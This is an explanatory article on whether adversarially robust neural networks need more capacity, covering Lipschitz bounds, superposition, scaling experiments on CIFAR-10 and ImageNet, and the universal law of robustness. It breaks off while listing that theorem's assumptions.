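# Does adversarial robustness require larger neural networks, and does superposition explain why?

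## What do robustness, capacity and superposition mean?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. The subject began with image classifiers, programs (now mostly neural networks) that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "7". For many trained networks, anyone with access to the model can compute a change to the picture that is too small to see but changes the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such changes to two independent groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy. The paper adds that these changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

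Networks that resist such changes often seem to need to be bigger than networks that are merely accurate, and some theorems suggest the same. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks represent information internally, explain the vulnerability differently. Comparing the two explanations requires careful definitions, especially of "capacity", which different authors use for different quantities.

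### Perturbations, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An input made of d numbers is a point x in d-dimensional space. An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ of size at most ε that an attacker adds to x to make the model misclassify the result, while the true label stays the same. Most papers measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once.

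The same ε allows much larger perturbations under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and brightness between 0 and 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, while changing a single pixel by 0.3 gives one of length 0.3. ε must also be small enough that the true label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then be right.

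Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation an attack finds within the allowed size. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, but checking every allowed one is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (a ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise), which makes it impractical for networks of interesting size. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly, and a better attack can only lower that count. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 out of 255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unchanged images. Within that limit, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% against an attack that takes one step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

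The multi-step attack in that comparison is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes how the model's loss, which measures how wrong the output is, varies with each input value, and moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the input leaves the allowed region, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

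min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the inputs that the attack produces. Brau and colleagues point out that because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, training minimises an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. The method makes networks harder to fool but doesn't guarantee that they will resist attacks nobody has tried.

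### The Lipschitz constant and the safe radius

A robustness guarantee needs a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs.

A two-class classifier can compute one score f(x) and answer "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L × r, so no perturbation of x shorter than |f(x)| / L can change the score's sign and therefore the answer.

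For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The score rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), so under the ℓ2 norm L = √(9 + 16) = 5. At the input (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the safe radius is 5 / 5 = 1. The perturbation (−0.6, −0.8) has exactly that length and moves the input to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero. Under the ℓ∞ norm both coordinates may move by the full amount, so the score can change by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and the safe radius is only 5/7, about 0.71.

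Doubling every coefficient would double both L and the score at (2, 1) to 10, so the radius would stay at 1. A high score is therefore not evidence of robustness unless we also know L.

With more than two classes, the network gives each class a score, and the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, replaces |f(x)|. Under the ℓ2 norm, the safe radius becomes margin / (√2 × L). The √2 appears because the attacker can lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) already contains this rule, and Brau and colleagues give the version for other norms. With scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 and L = 3, the margin is 1.5 and the radius is 1.5 / 4.24, or about 0.35. The radius guarantees only that the answer will not change, whether or not it is correct.

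A small L together with a decent margin makes a prediction safe, but a large L does not show that a prediction is unsafe, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, not just near that input. Suppose a function of one number equals 1 up to x = 0.5 and then falls with slope −100, crossing zero at x = 0.51. Its L is at least 100, so the formula certifies a radius of at most 0.01 at x = 0, although the true radius there is 0.51. Many theorems about robustness are about L, so they have the same limitation.

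L is also hard to determine for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, but usually a very loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, even if the true value is far smaller. The standard attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no finite L when inputs are unrestricted.

### What capacity can mean

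Capacity is, loosely, how much a model can fit or represent. Mądry and colleagues increased their networks' capacity by adding convolutional filters and widening layers. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure model size by the number of parameters, but they cite a related bound that concerns VC dimension instead. These quantities often rise together, which is probably why many authors use one word for all of them.

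The parameter count p is the number of adjustable weights. The width w is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. The number of hidden dimensions m is the number of coordinates in the internal vector that represents the input. In a plain layer of neurons, m equals w, but m is smaller than w when the network passes its information through a narrower linear layer between layers of neurons.

The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Here, the family is all the functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary. With two labels, three points in the plane can be labelled in eight ways, and straight lines can produce all eight if the points do not lie on one line. No set of four points allows all sixteen labellings, so the VC dimension of straight lines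 is 3. For ReLU networks, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension attainable with p parameters in k layers lies, up to constant factors, between p·k·log(p/k) and p·k·log p. Of two networks with equal p, the one with more layers can therefore have the larger VC dimension.

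A small network shows how freely the other three quantities can vary. It maps 10 inputs linearly to m hidden dimensions, feeds those to w ReLU neurons and combines the neurons' outputs into one. It has 10m + mw + w parameters, excluding biases.

| Network | Hidden dimensions m | Width w | Parameters p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 140 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 140 |

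Going from A to B doubles the hidden dimensions and cuts the width by more than half, while the parameter count stays at 80. Going from A to C doubles the width and adds 60 parameters, but keeps two hidden dimensions. Going from A to D keeps the width fixed. A report that "capacity" went up in one of these steps is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity increased.

The same thing happens at realistic scale. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers with 12 layers, 384 embedding dimensions and 1,536 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, which implies roughly 21 million parameters. They inserted a bottleneck of 20 to 100 dimensions just before the final scores for 100 classes. Narrowing the bottleneck from 100 dimensions to 20 removes about 39,000 parameters, under 0.2%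 of the total, but leaves the network only a fifth as many dimensions from which to compute its class scores.

### Features, superposition and interference

The number of hidden dimensions matters because a network has to represent its features in them. A feature is a property of the input, such as an image containing a curve at a certain angle or a sentence being in French, that the network represents as a direction in its hidden activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1 with m entries) and is present with strength aᵢ, the hidden vector is the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … over all F features.

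This picture is an assumption, and "feature" is less precisely defined than the formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any others a network might discover. The researchers lean towards the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to it, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

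A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has hidden dimensions (F > m). At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. But the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular, with only small overlaps, grows exponentially with m.

The overlaps have a price, and it appears when a later part of the network reads a feature back. The natural way to read feature j is to take the inner product of its direction with the hidden vector:

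readout of j = vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the false signal from other active features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. If the directions are perpendicular, every inner product in the sum is zero and the readout is exact.

When three features share two dimensions, the most even arrangement spaces their directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5.

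If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each reduces the other's readout by half, and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the −1, which leaves the correct two features at half strength. If the first has strength 1 and the second only 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets the second to 0 even though that feature is active. If all three have strength 1, their directions cancel, so h is the zero vector and all three readouts are 0.

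Elhage and colleagues assign each feature a share of a dimension. For directions of length 1, this share is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared inner products with every feature, including itself. In this arrangement, each feature's share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call this share the feature's "capacity", which is another meaning of the word. The total over all features cannot exceed m, so capacity in this sense is tied to hidden dimensions and has no fixed relation to p.

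The triangle works well only when features seldom occur together. Suppose each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. At least one is then active on about 14% of inputs, but two or more are active together on only 0.7%. So on roughly 95% of the inputs with any active feature, only one is active and the readout after the ReLU is exact. If each feature were active on half of inputs, two or more would be active together on half of all inputs.

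Elhage and colleagues observed this in networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two hidden dimensions. When most features were usually active in the training data, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored all five as a pentagon when each feature was absent 90% of the time. Neighbouring features in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively (about 0.31), and a ReLU alone does not remove this interference. The trained networks subtracted a small constant before the ReLU to remove it.

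Sparsity helps slightly differently in larger spaces. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their contributions partly cancel, so interference stays small. Two randomly chosen directions in 512 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√512, or 0.04, in magnitude, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Ten other active features of strength 1 then produce a combined interference of about √(10/512) = 0.14, which a threshold can filter out. Two hundred would produce about 0.6, close to the signal. Stevinson and colleagues base their account of adversarial vulnerability on the fact that an attacker is not limited to ordinary inputs.

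Stevinson and colleagues call superposition the norm in real networks, and point to models that have more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096. The output directions in these models therefore cannot all be perpendicular. This is weaker evidence of superposition inside a network, where nobody has a list of the features and F is unknown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Definitions of superposition also vary. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features that a linear readout can recover from those that need a non-linear one. The triangle needs the ReLU because no linear readout can recover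 three independent values from two numbers.

The theorems about capacity and the account of superposition both lead people to say that robustness takes a bigger network, but they may not be about the same thing, because they use different quantities. Bubeck and Sellke's universal law relates the Lipschitz constant to the number of data points, the input dimension and the parameter count p, for models that fit noisy labels closely. The superposition account uses the number of features F, the number of dimensions m and the angles between feature directions, but not p. Suppose a task requires four features. Networks A and B both have 80 parameters, but A must fit the features into two dimensions while B can give each its own. A bound that depends only on p is the same for both. Network C differs from A by 60 parameters, yet it must also fit the four features into two dimensions.

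## Do larger networks turn out more robust in experiments?

Larger networks are usually more robust, as long as they are trained adversarially. However, the gains from size are modest on photographs, and better training data has often raised robust accuracy more than extra parameters have.

### The first capacity experiments

Mądry and colleagues trained convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The smallest network had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4, and a fully connected layer of 64 neurons. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each size in three ways: on unchanged digits, against a one-step attack, and against PGD with ε = 0.3.

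Each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count. Two pooling layers shrink the 28 × 28 picture to 7 × 7, so the fully connected layer of the smallest network has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 = 12,544 weights, which is most of the network. After two doublings that layer has about 200,000 weights, and after four it has 3.2 million.

In Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the published curve, robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% near 2 × 10⁵ parameters, then climbs slowly to about 95% near 3 × 10⁶. Mądry's main MNIST network is the same size as the one that reached 95%, but it scored 89.3% against the strongest attack in the paper, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starting points. The 95% therefore probably reflects a weaker attack.

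The 10% at the lower end is the accuracy of guessing, since there are ten digits. Under PGD training, the small networks ended up giving the same answer for every picture. No perturbation can change a constant answer, but it is right only one time in ten. The same networks learned to classify unchanged digits accurately when Mądry and colleagues trained them in the ordinary way. The researchers argue that a small network has to sacrifice accuracy on ordinary images to get any robustness at all.

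The collapse also depends on how the network is trained. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) repeated the experiment with a modified form of adversarial training. A network with 2 and 4 filters and 64 fully connected units, the same sizes as Mądry's smallest, did not collapse. Only an even smaller network, with 1 and 2 filters and 32 units, collapsed, and only at one setting of the method. Avoiding collapse is much easier than reaching 90% robust accuracy. Still, some of the sharp jump near 2 × 10⁵ parameters probably comes from the training method rather than from a limit on what smaller networks can compute.

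Mądry and colleagues explain why robustness would need a bigger network in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's answer changes. A simple boundary may separate the data points but still cut through the regions around them that an attacker can reach.

Suppose two positive points lie at (−3, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), and a negative point lies at (0, −0.5). The horizontal line at height 0 separates them. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The positive squares contain (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the negative square contains (0, 0), halfway between them. No straight line has both outer points on one side and their midpoint on the other, so every linear classifier errs somewhere in the squares. The rule "positive if |x₁| > 1.5" classifies all three squares correctly, but a network needs two ReLU neurons to compute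 |x₁|, while a single linear function was enough for the original points.

This makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show whether digits or photographs are arranged like the three points, or how much more complicated their boundaries would have to be.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes of network. One was a ResNet, a network whose blocks add their output to their input, and the other was a version with ten times as many filters in its main layers. Each weight connects one filter's output to another filter, so the wider version has a hundred times as many weights between two such layers. As before, ε was 8/255.

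| Network | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Simple | Against PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Against PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Among the PGD-trained networks, the very large increase in width raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points and accuracy on unchanged images by 7.9 points. The added width therefore mainly helped recover the accuracy on unchanged images that the networks had lost through adversarial training.

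Without adversarial training, greater width gave almost no protection against PGD. After training against the one-step attack, both networks scored above 90% on that attack but 0.0% on PGD, regardless of width. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that networks with wider layers resisted simple gradient-based attacks better but remained vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a more careful optimisation to search for a perturbation. The paper's explanation is that widening shrinks the gradients that the simpler attacks follow. Testing only with a weak attack can therefore make larger networks look more robust than they are.

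### Deeper, wider, or smaller in the right place

The decision-boundary picture implies that adversarial images are harder to fit than ordinary ones. If so, robust accuracy should keep rising at network sizes where ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started with a 152-layer ResNet, which is already deep, and went up to 638 layers.

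Going from 152 to 338 layers raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 2.4 points and the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by 0.5 points. Accuracy under ordinary training had flattened by about 200 layers, while robust accuracy was still growing at 638. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks considered deep are still too shallow for adversarial training and underfit the perturbed images. The 638-layer adversarially trained network also classified 68.7% of unperturbed images correctly, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer one.

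Their attack differs from the one on CIFAR-10. It can change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255, which is a lot for ImageNet, but it is targeted, meaning it succeeds only if the network outputs a particular wrong class chosen at random. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class. The absolute scores are therefore hard to compare with other ImageNet results, but the comparison between depths is fair.

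Training choices mattered far more than depth in the same study. A 152-layer network trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images scored 20.9% under attack. Dropping the clean images raised this to 39.2%, a gain more than seven times as large as that from doubling the depth.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks, mainly on CIFAR-10, to separate such influences. They used WideResNets, which most later work on CIFAR-10 also uses. A WRN-28-10 has 28 layers with ten times the filters of the basic design, and 36 million parameters. A WRN-34-20 has 186 million parameters and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

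With plain adversarial training, the 36-million-parameter network reached 50.8% robust accuracy and the 186-million-parameter network reached 52.9%. Ten repetitions of the smaller run varied by only about 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it's small for a fivefold increase in parameters. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by a second classifier, to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 58.4%. Averaging the weights over the course of training, which adds no parameters, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points without the extra data.

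Gowal and colleagues conclude that deeper networks can be more robust than wider ones with the same number of parameters. A WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as a WRN-28-20 but was more robust by 0.96 points without extra data and 0.66 points with it.

They also found that weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. One WRN-70-16 had 71.1% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, but only 60.6% against a stronger set of attacks. An error that large would hide any of the effects of network size in the study.

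Widening a network can raise its robust accuracy without making its predictions more stable. The loss in TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, has one term for errors on unchanged images and another for how much perturbations change the network's output. Researchers who tracked both terms found that the second got worse in wider networks. Robust accuracy can still rise because it counts images that the network classifies correctly both with and without the attack, and a wider network may classify more of the unchanged images correctly.

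Mądry's CIFAR-10 results fit this reading. The wide PGD-trained network had higher accuracy under attack than the simple one (45.8% against 43.7%), but the attack overturned a larger share of its correct predictions. The wide network kept about 52% of its 87.3% clean accuracy, while the simple network kept about 55% of its 79.4%.

Robustness also depends on which parts of the network are wide. A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 has three stages, which process the image at successively lower resolution and with more filters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) took a WRN-34-10 and reduced the width multiplier of one stage at a time from 10 to 8, 6, 4 or 2. Narrowing either of the first two stages to 4 reduced robustness, and narrowing it further to 2 changed little. Narrowing the last stage could improve robustness, although going from 4 to 2 reduced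 it. Reducing the depth of each stage had broadly similar effects.

The last stage also contains most of the parameters. In a WRN-34-10, the stages have 160, 320 and 640 filters per layer, and the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. With equally many layers in each stage, the last one has 16/21 of the weights, or about 76%. Cutting its width multiplier from 10 to 6 removes about half of the network's parameters. So a network can become more robust while losing a large share of its parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness depends on the total count.

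*RobArch* (2023) found something similar in ResNet-50, a network with four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The most robust arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1, so the first three stages grew and the last shrank. It also found that combining three width settings that had each helped separately made the network less robust.

These scores are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) avoids this problem by training networks with a provable upper limit on their error under every allowed perturbation. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, widening the network eightfold lowered that limit from 6.5% to 4.8%, while widening it sixteenfold lowered it only to 5.3%. Making the network deeper lowered the limit from 5.3% to 4.2%. Weak attacks therefore don't fully explain the benefit of size. However, a network trained this way may be robust in ways that the proof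 technique cannot verify, and it would then get a worse score than it deserves.

### Size against data and compute

Networks from different papers usually differ in more than size. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, includes a few sets of networks that share a training recipe but differ in size. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and replaces the result where a stronger evaluation is known. Two of these recipes, both from 2021, added images from a generative model to CIFAR-10. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255, with a rounded parameter count for the smallest network.

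| Network | Parameters | First recipe, 1 million generated images | Second recipe, 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.63% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 60.75% | 63.44% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 64.25% | 66.11% |

Within each recipe, the larger network is always more robust, but the gains shrink quickly. Roughly tripling the parameters, from 11 to 36 million, adds four or five points, while the next increase, more than sevenfold, adds about three. With the first recipe, adding another 36 layers to the WRN-70-16 gained only 0.4 points.

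Later training methods have changed the scores by similar amounts with no change in network size. By 2024 RobustBench listed a WRN-28-10 with 67.73% accuracy under attack, higher than either WRN-70-16 in the table. Its training used 20 million generated images and a different loss function. With ordinary training, the same architecture has 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images and 0.0% under attack.

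Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the trade-off between size and data systematically. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, on datasets of 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators that differed in quality, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image once. They then fitted a formula to the results. With p for parameters and n for training images, it has the form

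loss = A / p^α + B / n^β + E

The first term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the second the penalty for having too little data. E is what would remain if both were unlimited. The constants B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, so the formula can also estimate what perfect images would achieve. (The loss here is the TRADES loss, which mixes ordinary and adversarial performance.)

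Training these networks on n images takes about 7,822 × p × n arithmetic operations, where p is the number of parameters. The usual estimate for language models is 6 × p × n, with n counting tokens instead of images. The multiplier is larger here because convolution reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and because every training step includes ten steps of PGD. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of the network means halving the number of images.

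In the runs with good images, the best parameter count grew as the 0.56th power of compute and the best number of images as the 0.43rd power. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many images. The formula gives exponents close to one half for both, so size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the compute should go to a larger network, because poor images are less useful.

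According to every version of the fit, the previous leading network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, using the same amount of compute. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. With more compute, they trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples and reached 73.71%.

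Unlike the RobustBench table, this comparison shows that a larger network is better for a fixed number of images but may be worse for a fixed amount of computation, because it then sees fewer images. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same predicted loss.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and perfect images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the record network. The curve is clearly flattening, but the exact figure of 10³⁰ is unreliable because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from networks no larger than 316 million parameters, and different versions of the fit give different values for the remaining loss.

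The plateau may be due more to the test than to the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 adversarial images that fooled their best network to three members of the team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like another class. These changes aren't strictly adversarial perturbations, because they don't preserve the true label. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people would get all the remaining test images right, average human accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from the research team are a very small sample, but if the estimate is roughly correct, we shouldn't expect a network of any size to score much above 90% on this benchmark.

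On CIFAR-10, then, computation limits robustness more than parameter count does, and the best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset together.

### Robust models in 2026

The WRN-94-16 was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, two years after its publication. It has 94 layers and should have about 365 million parameters, since going from 70 to 82 layers at the same width raises the count from 267 million to 316 million. A modified version that suppresses small variations in the network's activations scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered that to 73.10%.

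For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies from 26% to 64% at ε = 4/255, half the usual limit on CIFAR-10. One of the stronger models is a Swin-L (a vision transformer with roughly 200 million parameters) with the same modification to its activations.

| Model | Dataset and ε | Parameters | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
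| WRN-82-8 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Modified Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | about 200 million | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The 64% may not be the best result achieved on ImageNet, because *VanillaBench*'s collection is evidently incomplete. Its CIFAR-10 scores also stop at 64%, well below the top score on RobustBench.

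In the first three rows, the last few points of robust accuracy come with large increases in network size. Robust accuracy is 3.9 points higher at 79 million parameters than at 36 million, and another 2.1 points higher at about 365 million. The training data and methods also differ between these networks, so size alone did not produce either gain.

*VanillaBench* also compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. None of the robust networks was as accurate as its ordinary counterpart on unchanged images, and the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where the architectures matched directly. Enlarging a network can offset this loss of accuracy, as in Mądry's experiment, but current robust networks still show it.

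The work discussed here includes no ImageNet study similar in kind and scale to that of Bartoldson and colleagues, so it is harder to say what limits robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes impressive ImageNet results to larger models such as Swin-L, and identifies the computation required for adversarial training as the obstacle to further progress. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that the obstacle is model size itself, since their law would require at least ten billion parameters.

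Some claims about size and robustness concern disturbances other than worst-case perturbations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that the success rate of its attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, across models from ResNet-50 to the much larger DINOv2-G. That figure is an average over random noise, geometric masks, pasted objects and collections of corrupted or stylised images. None of these attacks searches for the worst perturbation within a small distance of the original image, so a model can do well against all of them and still have robust accuracy near zero.

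Results about parameter counts and ℓ∞ perturbations don't directly predict how robust language models will be, because the attacks are different. An attacker on an image classifier can change each pixel value of a fixed picture by at most a small amount, ε. An attacker on a language model usually chooses words or tokens, for instance by adding a string of text to a request, and may change the input as visibly as they like. There is often no ε to hold constant when comparing a small model with a large one, and success may mean obtaining a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from their own results that robustness may be impractical for much larger general-purpose models if it remains out of reach on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10.

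### Could a small network be robust?

Every experiment above trains a network and then attacks it. When a small network does badly, its score doesn't show whether no choice of weights would make it robust, or whether such weights exist and training failed to find them.

Poor robustness often seems to be due to training. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a WRN-34-10, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. It has about 46 million parameters, a quarter of the 186 million in a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide. A PreActResNet-18 with 11 million parameters now reaches 58.63%. In 2018, someone might have concluded from the available networks that 50% robust accuracy required more than 46 million parameters, which would have been too high by a factor of at least four.

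Results from pruning, which removes weights from a network, support the same conclusion. RobustBench includes a compressed WRN-28-10 with 57.14% robust accuracy, close to the 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues obtained from an uncompressed WRN-70-16. The compressed network was trained on extra data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show that a network with far fewer weights can match a large one trained on less data.

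Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network and found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies a pixel's brightness by a constant, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. Small changes to a dark pixel have no effect because the product stays below the threshold. The second layer was also sparse, because it had only three useful input channels.

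The trained network was thus much larger, at least in its first layer, than its learned function seemed to require. The spare filters may have helped training find the three useful ones. The researchers also tried building these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

Finding one small robust network would disprove the claim that robustness needs a large one. Failed training runs can't prove the claim, however many there are, because a proof has to rule out every possible setting of a small network's weights, including settings that no known training method would find.

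## What does the universal law of robustness say, and how is it proved?

Under the universal law of robustness, a model with few parameters that fits noisy training labels very closely must have a large Lipschitz constant. The law covers every possible setting of the model's weights at once. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved it in a paper that won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021. Bubeck said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) that they were studying adversarial examples and had not set out to study model size.

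### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture about one of the simplest kinds of neural network. A two-layer network with w neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(u₁ · x + b₁) + a₂ψ(u₂ · x + b₂) + … (w terms)

Each neuron takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector u, adds a constant b, and applies an activation function ψ, such as the ReLU. The network outputs the sum of the results, weighted by a.

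Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network that fits all the labels has

L ≥ c√(n/w)

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n, d or w.

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network can only memorise them. Fitting n labels means satisfying n equations. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so w neurons have roughly wd, and about n/d neurons are enough. To keep L from growing with n, however, w must be of order n, or about one neuron per data point. For 100,000 points in 100 dimensions, a network needs about 1,000 neurons to fit the labels at all and about 100,000 to fit them smoothly.

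No function can do better than a constant L on such data. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost perpendicular, so they are about √2 apart. If their labels differ, f has to change by 2 over that distance, which requires a slope of about √2 however large the network is.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when n is about as large as d, and for activation functions that are polynomials of degree q when n is about d^q. They also proved a weaker version that replaces L with an upper limit on L, calculated from the spectral norm of the weight matrix (the most that the matrix can stretch a vector). It is weaker because the upper limit can be large even when L is small. Their experiments supported the conjecture, but their proofs didn't cover the case that matters most in practice, ReLU networks with far more data points than input dimensions.

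### The theorem and its assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke extended the conjecture from two-layer networks to almost any model with p adjustable parameters, and from random labels to labels that are only partly random. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels lie between −1 and 1.
- The labels contain noise. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs, and it must be greater than zero.
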